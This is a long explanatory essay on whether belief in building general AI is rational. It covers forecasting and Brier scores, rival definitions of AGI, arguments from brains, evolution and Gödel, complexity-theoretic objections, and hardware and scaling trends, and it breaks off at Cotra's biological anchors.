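# The Rationality of Faith in AI Research Progress

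## What it means to believe that general AI can be built

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI, is a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that serious work on intelligent machines began after the Second World War, and that many researchers were working on them by the late 1950s. None of them could prove that the work would succeed. Critics have told them ever since that the goal is impossible, that their methods are wrong, that the field's forecasts have often been wrong, or that they are optimistic because of money and the company they keep.

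As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work autonomously for long stretches, finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have settled famous open problems in mathematics. They also make elementary mistakes, and they do not update their knowledge from experience as people do. People disagree about whether this amounts to general AI, or to most of the way there.

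### Three claims

"I believe we can build general AI" may express any of three claims. The possibility claim is that a machine with general intelligence can exist. The programme claim is that a particular line of research, such as writing down common sense in formal logic or training ever larger neural networks, can produce one. The date claim is that one will exist by a stated year.

The programme claim and the date claim each entail the possibility claim, so a consistent person gives the possibility claim at least as high a probability as either of them. The possibility claim entails neither of the other two. The programme claim and the date claim also don't entail each other, because a sound method might take two centuries to produce general AI, and general AI might arrive in ten years by a method nobody has thought of yet.

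McCarthy made three separate claims in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum he wrote with the US defence research agency ARPA in mind. He wrote that machines would ultimately do any intellectual task that humans can do, and do it faster and more reliably. He also thought that much of the work at the time was heading in the wrong direction. Finally, he held that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme with a substantial chance of success by a set time. He thought the problem was about as hard as designing an artificial animal in DNA that would have specified properties and breed true.

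In his best-known remark, McCarthy said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take five to 500 years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, found the remark in a 1977 article, though McCarthy was using the range by 1972. In 1978 he gave the same range for domestic robots. By 1981 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was repeating the line as "four to 400 years".

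McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years from 1977 is hardly a forecast, since, as Muehlhauser notes, much depends on how he spread his probability across it. If he spread it evenly over the years, the chance of general AI within 50 years of 1977 is 45/495, or about 9%. If he gave the years from 5 to 50 the same total weight as those from 50 to 500, the chance is 50%. McCarthy chose neither distribution, and his confidence that general AI can be built is consistent with both.

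McCarthy held the same view a quarter of a century later. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether we will ever reach human-level AI, answered "Sure", and said it might take 5 years or 500. He also asked whether more of the same would be enough, meaning computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts, or bigger neural nets, and answered "No". That last answer denied several programme claims at once, and it looks the shakiest today because much bigger neural networks, along with some new ideas, produced the systems of 2026.

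McCarthy declined to predict when general AI would be built because most researchers thought it needed fundamental new ideas, and no one can predict when those will come. This is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but a weaker reason to give no probabilities at all. Insurers, for example, cannot predict when a particular house will burn down, but they can still estimate the risk and set a premium.

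### Why nobody can prove it in advance

One working machine would verify the claim that general AI can be built, but no number of failures would refute it, because the next attempt might succeed. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, made fun of this in a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser reprints. After Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and remarked that people enjoy talking about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. A claim that general AI will be built by a certain date is easier to refute, because people can check it once the date passes.

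The closest thing to an advance proof that general AI can be built starts from Turing's result that a computer with enough memory can imitate any machine. If the brain is a machine, a computer can imitate the brain. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, accepted this at the same discussion, with two provisos. The imitation may run far more slowly than the original, and the programmer needs an exact description of the machine to be imitated, which nobody had for the brain. The argument also assumes that the brain is a machine in the relevant sense, which is a claim about the world that mathematics cannot prove.

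Proving a programme claim would be even harder. It would take a theory of intelligence complete enough to prove from a design alone that it must work. Anyone who had such a theory would already have done most of the work of building the machine.

So researchers have relied on other things. In the 1973 memorandum, McCarthy based his confidence on one general principle, that intelligence is a mechanism and that people can understand and program any mechanism. He admitted that the evidence had barely changed in twenty years. In his revision, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), he relied only partly on this principle and added that researchers had had considerable success in programming the mechanisms they understood.

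The addition matters because an observer can check partial success, though it is less clear what that success supports. A program that does well on a simplified problem shows that its method works on that problem, but the method may not work on harder ones. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that used the term "first-step fallacy" for assuming that it will. Others have since pointed to the brain as a working example, to trends in computing, and to the measured record of forecasters. Such evidence can change a probability considerably without amounting to proof.

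### Belief, credence, hope, faith and pursuit

A person can have several attitudes toward a claim that nobody can prove. A researcher in 1975, for example, might have started a ten-year project to build a program that learns by reading books. The claim is that her project will lead to general AI.

A person believes that general AI can be built if she takes the claim to be true. Her credence is the probability she gives it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If her credence is 0.05, she thinks the claim is very probably false, so she does not believe it.

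She can still hope. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* article sets out the standard account, on which to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible, even with a very small credence. Faith requires more: in the article's example, if there is a 95% chance of rain, you can hope for a dry picnic but should not have faith in one. Our researcher, with a credence of 0.05, is in the same position.

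Now suppose an early success raises her credence to 0.4. She still does not believe the claim, but faith is now an option. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's sense, she has faith if she stops looking for evidence on whether to commit, takes the risk, and carries on when some later results are bad. She might, for example, turn down a safer job and stay with the project through two poor years. Philosophers disagree over whether faith also requires belief, but most agree that it involves wanting the claim to be true. A person who expects general AI and dreads it therefore has belief without faith.

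Pursuit means working on a method because it is worth trying, and it requires neither belief nor faith. Back at 0.05, our researcher might pursue the project because it is cheap, because nobody else is trying it, or because its failure would teach her something. She can review the evidence every month and drop the project next year. McCarthy, for example, had worked on the logical approach since 1958, but in the 2004 slides he introduced his own ideas with the warning that "most likely they are not enough".

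His case also shows that one person can take a different attitude to each claim. McCarthy believed that general AI was possible, pursued a programme that he did not expect to be sufficient, and declined to name a date. The rationality of each has to be judged separately. Whether his belief was rational depends on the evidence, while whether his choice of work was rational also depends on what was at stake, the resources it required, and what else he could have been doing.

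### How forecasters keep score

Credences about dates are the part of the researcher's belief that other people can check. To estimate whether her program will work within ten years, she could list the remaining problems and judge how long each will take, which psychologists call the inside view. Or she could ignore the details and ask how often similar past projects have succeeded, which is the outside view. Those projects are her reference class, and the share that succeeded is the base rate.

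The hard part is choosing the reference class. In 1975, the base rate of success was zero among earlier attempts to build general AI, but a good deal higher among hard scientific problems that people had worked on for generations. McCarthy used the second class. In 1973 he compared AI with genetics before the DNA breakthrough, and in 2004 he said that lots of difficult scientific problems have been solved. He also knew of critics who used the first class and concluded that AI could never reach human level because it had not done so yet. Both arguments take the outside view. Any project that eventually succeeds would also show a run of failures in its early years, so the zero rate is weaker evidence against general AI than it seems, though it does count against predictions that general AI will arrive soon.

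A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the things she gives a 70% chance come true. The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. Take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

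Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each. If eight of them happen, her average squared error is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%. If only five happen, her average is 0.34, which is worse. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. It also rewards honesty, because a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating her actual credence.

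Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives every day of the year the average chance of rain will be well calibrated, but her forecasts will not help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The Brier score distinguishes her from a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones.

General AI fits this scheme badly because it arrives once or not at all. A forecast of whether it will arrive by 2050 can't be scored until it does or 2050 comes, and even then there is only one result to score. Surveys therefore include questions that can be settled sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people selected for a measured record of accurate forecasts. Besides general AI, the institute asked the panel how long a software task AI would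 complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Answers to that question are some evidence of a forecaster's judgement, though someone who is good at predicting the next eight months can still be poor at predicting the next thirty years.

### What the forecasts are about

Scoring also requires agreement on what counts as the event. Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that if the ordinary meaning of the words settled whether machines can think, one might as well take a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question with another.

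Two recent definitions of general AI set very different tests for whether it has been built. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal by 33 authors, instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and measures each with tests adapted from human psychological testing. GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%.

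No human meets the institute's standard, because nobody outperforms nine-tenths of lawyers, nine-tenths of accountants, and nine-tenths of the workers in every other office job. The other standard is defined so that most well-educated adults meet it. A machine could pass its psychological tests and still be a mediocre lawyer, or cost six times as much as a good one. A machine that kept good notes could also do office work superbly while failing the tests for long-term memory. Forecasts based on the two definitions are therefore about different events, and a person could reasonably give them dates decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists another definition in use, which identifies general AI by its ability to form and pursue complex goals in many areas without anyone specifying how.

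In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are general AI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions, because there was too little evidence on how far AI had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so individual results may since have changed. The disagreement between definitions is the more durable finding, since all of them were applied to the same evidence.

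People can disagree about what a system has achieved even when the test is fixed. In September 2026 the testing organisation ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

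### The main positions in December 2026

Some people believe that general AI is already here. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test.

Others expect general AI soon. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now gives a date of 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he was saying five to ten years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that general AI exists, and gives 2050 as the date if they do.

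Others accept that general AI is possible but doubt the programme to build it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), for example, argues that aiming directly at general AI is premature on any definition, because the abilities it would depend on are not yet in place. A few commentators deny that anyone will ever reach general AI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) records this view, along with the view that current models have already reached a kind of general AI.

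These dates differ partly because the forecasters define general AI differently. In April 2026, Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning as still missing. These are cognitive abilities, similar to those that *A Definition of AGI* measures. The panel's 2050 date is for AI that outperforms top professionals in every desk job at a tolerable price, so Hassabis could be right about 2029 without the panel being wrong.

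## The argument that brains show general intelligence is possible

The oldest reason for thinking that people can build general AI is that something with general intelligence already exists. A human brain weighs less than a kilogram and a half, and it can learn chess, medicine or carpentry. If matter arranged in one way can do this, it seems that somebody could arrange other matter to do it too. In steps:

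1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. A brain is a physical system, whose parts interact according to physical laws.
3. What one physical system does, people can build another to do.
4. Therefore people can build a machine with general intelligence.

Philosophers have mostly disputed whether the brain is only a physical system. To an engineer, the claim that we can build another such system looks weaker, because "can build" has two meanings. The sun is a physical system and no law of physics forbids a second one, but nobody is going to build one. If the claim means only that the laws of physics allow another such system, it is very plausible, but it implies only that general AI could exist. If it means that engineers have the ability to build one, or will get it, it needs separate support, which most later versions of the argument try to offer.

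### From Dartmouth to Chalmers

The founders of AI used a version of this argument that leaves the brain out. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which McCarthy (1955) wrote with three colleagues, asked for ten men to work for two months. They would start from the "conjecture" that people could in principle describe learning, and everything else about intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to imitate it. It was right to call this a conjecture, because intelligence could obey physical laws and still be too hard to describe precisely, just as nobody can describe a waterfall drop by drop. The conjecture also falls well short of supporting the proposal's prediction that a well-chosen group working together for a summer would make a significant advance on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

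In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good turned the argument into a route. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Good pointed out that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were spent in human form. He inferred that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would follow at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People would then have to educate it. (Good also named a year for all this, which was much too early.)

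Good inferred how hard a step would be for engineers from how long it took evolution, but engineers have taken the steps in a different order. He described his lizard as "totally unable to play draughts". When he wrote, there were already programs that had learned to play draughts, but nobody had built anything like a lizard.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a system a machine if it consists of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He then argues:

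1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be such AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is something that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers supports the claim about capacity by arguing that computers can in principle simulate microphysical processes to any desired accuracy, and that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit.

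A dualist can still reject the argument's first step. If some part of the mind is nonphysical, affects behaviour, and cannot be imitated, then emulating the brain will not reproduce what people do. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this stronger kind, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulated brain might behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. The objection doesn't apply to general AI as defined here either, because the definition concerns the work a machine can do.

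### Shannon's two provisos

In 1961 Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, attached two caveats to the argument. The first was that simulating a brain "as closely as anyone likes" may take longer than anyone can wait. A computer that imitates a different machine usually has to take many steps for each step of the original.

The number of operations needed to simulate a brain depends on how much of its detail matters. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) collects some figures for a single neuron. Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. A still finer model takes at least a thousand times more than that. A computer just fast enough to run the simple model in real time would therefore need 20 minutes for each second of the realistic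 model, and about two weeks or more for each second of the finer one. A machine that slow could still show that general intelligence is possible in principle, but it would be too slow to do any job.

Shannon thought his other proviso, the need for an exact description of the brain, was more important. Two years later he added that even if engineers had ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the number of neurons, they would have no idea how to connect them.

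In remarks that Muehlhauser reprints, Shannon guessed that tasks like recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer, but he did not conclude that the project was hopeless. The components of this computer would work in groups, and no single component would have a simple, describable job. He warned that such a machine might be very difficult to invent. His description fits a modern neural network fairly well, although he expected little from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough.

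Training eventually got round his proviso. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and a training program repeatedly adjusts those strengths until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. A programmer can therefore produce a network that recognises faces by describing the training, without anyone having to describe how the finished network does it.

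### Ten layers in a tenth of a second

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, justified working on such networks with a more specific argument from the brain. He explained it in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, looking back at a slide he had shown ten years earlier.

The argument starts from the slowness of neurons. If a neuron needs about a hundredth of a second to take in signals and respond, a brain has time for only about ten sequential steps in a tenth of a second, however many neurons work in parallel at each step. People can recognise a face or a spoken word in roughly that time, so about ten steps must be enough to do it.

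An artificial network could have ten layers, one for each step, with connections copied from the person's brain. Each layer would work on the output of the one before. If artificial neurons are similar enough to real ones, the network would do whatever the person did in that tenth of a second. Loops in the brain aren't a problem, because a neuron that acts at the third step and again at the seventh would appear in both layers. Sutskever chose ten layers because that was about the depth researchers knew how to train at the time.

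The argument accounts well for speed, since a computer with enough hardware can run through ten layers quickly. Its assumption that an artificial neuron can match a real one is less secure. If one real neuron does the work of a hundred artificial ones, the network must be much bigger or deeper, though the conclusion still holds with different numbers. More seriously, the argument shows only that a good set of connections exists. Nobody copied those connections from a brain, so training had to find them or something equally good, and the speed of neurons doesn't guarantee that training can do this.

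Most intellectual work also takes far longer than a tenth of a second. A mathematician who spends a week on a proof has time for about 60 million steps of a hundredth of a second each. One can run a network repeatedly on its own output, as language models do when they write a text word by word. But this will match the mathematician only if the network can retain what it worked out on Monday and use it properly on Friday, which the ten-layer argument doesn't address.

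### Does evolution show that the task is feasible?

Evolution produced a design for human-level intelligence, which seems relevant to the worry about whether anyone will find the right one. Chalmers argues that evolution did this without any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should in principle manage it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison with flight in 1976, noting that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

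One way to build on this argument is to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. They calculated that even another century of progress at the usual pace would not close the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by leaving out parts of evolution irrelevant to intelligence, such as parasites and immune systems, but nobody knew whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

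The remaining, looser argument is that blind search found intelligence, so the problem cannot be extremely hard, and clever engineers will probably solve it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved no matter how rarely that happens. Whether it happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who can ask the question will see that evolution succeeded on their planet. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way we get evidence filters out the cases that would have counted against the argument.

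Suppose a universe has 1,000 planets with life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, observers appear on 500 of them, and if it is hard, on just one. You start with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, then take into account that observers evolved on Earth.

If you treat Earth as a planet drawn at random from the 1,000, the chance of this was 0.5 if intelligence is easy and 0.001 if it is hard. Your new credence that it is easy is

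(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.998

which would make the evolutionary argument very strong. But you could not have drawn one of the empty planets, because nobody is there to do the drawing. Suppose instead that you reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. Every observer lives on a planet where observers evolved, so the chance of your evidence is 1 either way:

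(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

You have learned nothing about how hard it was.

Philosophers call the rule behind this second calculation the self-sampling assumption. Some also accept the self-indication assumption, that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy hypothesis predicts 500 times as many planets with observers as the hard one, so adding this rule brings your credence in the easy hypothesis to 500/501, or about 0.998 again. The evolutionary argument can therefore be very strong or worthless, depending on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence.

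If the rival hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the self-indication assumption can multiply the odds against that hypothesis by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom write that someone who follows the assumption should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence favors the rival hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. Many people will object that no amount of reflection on one's own existence should outweigh such strong biological evidence.

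Without that rule, the argument needs evidence that is not subject to the selection effect. Clever animals outside our own ancestry are a good candidate, because we would be here to ask the question whether or not they were intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. To continue the example, suppose such animals turn up on 90% of observers' planets if intelligence is easy to evolve and on 30% if it is hard. Finding them on Earth raises your credence that intelligence is easy to evolve from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

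The percentages are invented, and there are two reasons to keep the update modest. Octopus brains may work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program can't be extended into a general reasoner. And all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so if the evolution of neurons was the unlikely step, comparing the animals would not show that.

Timing gives further, mixed evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence took a suspiciously large part of the time available on Earth. If it typically evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves earlier in our planet's history, so perhaps it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable and we were lucky. But the same kind of model also gives evidence against many very improbable steps. If Earth would have stayed habitable for another 1.1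 billion years and intelligence required seven such steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. The model also implies that at most one such step is likely in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This somewhat supports Good's hunch that the last stretch, from a clever animal to Newton, was relatively short.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument still has moderate support if one rejects the self-indication assumption, and strong support if one accepts it. They don't dispute that brains exist. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, engineers don't have to repeat the search, because they can study a finished brain or train a machine on what people have written. Copying can be much easier than inventing, though again we can't infer from evolution how much easier.

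### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some critics hold that no machine could ever have a human mind's abilities. The best-known argument for this uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence about numbers that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this sentence". Because the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the sentence, so it is true.

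The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates people from machines. A machine that proves theorems works from a fixed set of axioms and rules, so there is a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, and so can do something the machine can't, for any such machine. The librarian Mortimer Taube also used the theorem against machine intelligence that year, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in the 1990s.

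But the mathematician can show only that the sentence is true if the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To go further than the machine, she must know that its axioms are consistent. She may be confident of this for simple axioms, but she has no way of telling for a system as complicated as a working copy of her own mind, which might be inconsistent, since people regularly contradict themselves. Turing remarked in 1950 that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. In a related objection to Taube, Muehlhauser says it is unclear why machines can't be intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem if brains can.

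Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would rule out general AI only on ordinary computers. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards it as a mechanical system. Chalmers replies that people could then build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. The argument would still rule out nearly all current approaches, which rely on ordinary computers.

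Gödel's theorem also gives no reason to expect computers to be bad at mathematics in practice. Mathematicians would hardly ever need to ask about the sentence it constructs for a given machine. So when AI systems settle famous open problems, they don't refute Lucas, but they do show how little we can infer from his argument about the work machines can do.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

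van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, attack from a different direction. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, and hence that a machine could have it in principle. They claim to prove that nobody can get there in practice by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many perfect samples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, whose behaviour is human-like just slightly more often than chance. For a situation *s*, let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the ones a human might show. She needs

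Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε

where ε is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, though not too fast. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, picking at random succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia has to do a little better than 1%. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow explosively with the size of the input. In the puzzle, you receive samples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could feed it the samples and test the program it produced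 on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, you would know that a perfect predictor existed, and if it kept failing, you would know that none did. Since this would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, no such learning method exists.

van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. To solve the puzzle, the learning method must handle samples that can follow almost any pattern a computer can generate efficiently. Dr Ingenia's method only has to handle human behaviour, which is far from arbitrary. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves, and people writing English mostly produce grammatical sentences. A method could use such regularities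 to learn what people do and still fail at the puzzle. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known for decades.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing its samples of human behaviour with labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection used to train image-recognition programs. Nothing in the mathematics depends on the samples being human behaviour, so the same proof would show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even show that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

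A better proof might close the gap by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour contains patterns as hard as any in the puzzle. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and may only ever carry out algorithms close to ones already known. Learning becomes easier if the training data include what people write down along the way. Without those notes, the task may be impossible merely because information is missing, just as nobody can learn to predict a coded message without the key. He rejects the proof but does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. That leaves the question open, and the relevant evidence is then the performance of trained systems.

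### Cost, method and date

Penrose thinks the brain is a mechanical system, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition may be computation, so neither gives any reason to deny that an intelligent machine could exist. Anyone who denies this must hold that the mind does things no artificial physical system could do. Few researchers hold that view, though no experiment has strictly ruled it out.

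Brains are much less informative about cost. They show that living tissue can produce general intelligence on the energy from a few meals a day, but a computer that imitated the tissue might cost more to run than the people it replaced. In 1962, Good guessed the cost at 10⁸·⁷ dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His steps from lizard to Newton don't imply this or any other figure.

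The existence of brains also gives no reason to prefer one method of building AI over most others. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program by hand. He doubted that hand-written programs would succeed, but not because brains exist, since that fact would have encouraged the people writing them as much as anyone else. Sutskever's argument does support neural networks in particular, because it assumes that their units resemble neurons, but that assumption makes the argument easier to dispute.

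Brains were equally good evidence for general AI in 1956 and in 2026, so they can't show when it will arrive. Similarly, people could watch birds in both 1500 and 1900, but this couldn't tell them whether aeroplanes were four centuries or a few years away. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though his credence that it would arrive before 2100 was somewhat over one half. He based this on his view that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had yet come close. Forecasters need evidence that changes over time to be more definite about the date.

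## The argument from trends in computing and performance

Computers get faster and AI systems get better, so both can give forecasters the changing evidence that brains cannot. Optimists usually turn such a trend into a date in four steps. They choose a quantity, fit a growth rate to its past values, choose a level that stands for general AI, and read off when the quantity will reach that level. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the last step is

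time left = log₂(threshold / present value) × doubling time

Something that has to grow 32-fold needs five doublings, which take ten years if each takes two.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the forecaster also assumes that the quantity being extrapolated is related to intelligence, that it will keep growing at the same rate, and that a machine at the threshold would be general AI. Being right about two of these assumptions doesn't help much if the third is badly wrong.

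### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, the roboticist who compared AI with flight, based his forecast on the computing power that a given sum of money buys. In a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he estimated the power needed to match a brain by starting with the retina, whose function engineers understood fairly well. He reckoned that the retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the same work. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing tissue, so Moravec scaled the figure up to about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for a whole brain. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

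Moravec's hardware forecast more or less came true. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia began selling in 2022 for about $1,600, performs around 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second. That is impressive for a forecast made 24 years ahead, but the card can't do any intellectual work without a program. Moravec expected the programs to follow, because he thought slow computers had held AI researchers back for decades.

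Moravec's threshold is also uncertain. The neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom compared differ by a factor of more than a thousand in the computing they require. If a brain's work took a thousand times more computing than Moravec thought, the hardware would need ten more doublings, or 15 years at 18 months each. He also counted only the computing power needed to run a mind, not the power needed to train one.

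### What the scaling laws predict

Training a bigger network costs more, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the benefit is predictable for language models. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large amount of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%.

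Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable connection strengths in the network. Given enough data, the loss followed

*L*(*N*) = (*c* / *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or about 0.95, so it cuts the loss by 5%. To halve the loss, one would need a model about 9,000 times bigger. The shape of the network hardly mattered: making it much deeper and narrower, or the reverse, changed the loss by only a few percent over a wide range.

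Before this formula, someone who wanted to build a network 100 times bigger had little more than a hunch that it would be worth the money. With it, she could calculate in advance that the loss would fall by about 30%. OpenAI built a network of roughly that size, GPT-3, in the same year, and its results stayed close to the predicted curve. This supported a programme claim, because it gave researchers a reason, based on measurements, to expect that larger networks of the same kind would work better.

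Researchers could not use the loss curve to predict a date for general AI, because nobody knows what loss a general AI would have. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the small exponents as diminishing returns, which is correct for the loss. It is harder to say how much a 5% cut in loss improves a model's abilities, because many words in a text are easy to guess, and some of the remaining errors may come where guessing right requires following the argument.

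### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report usually known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined Moravec's comparison with the cost of training. She estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

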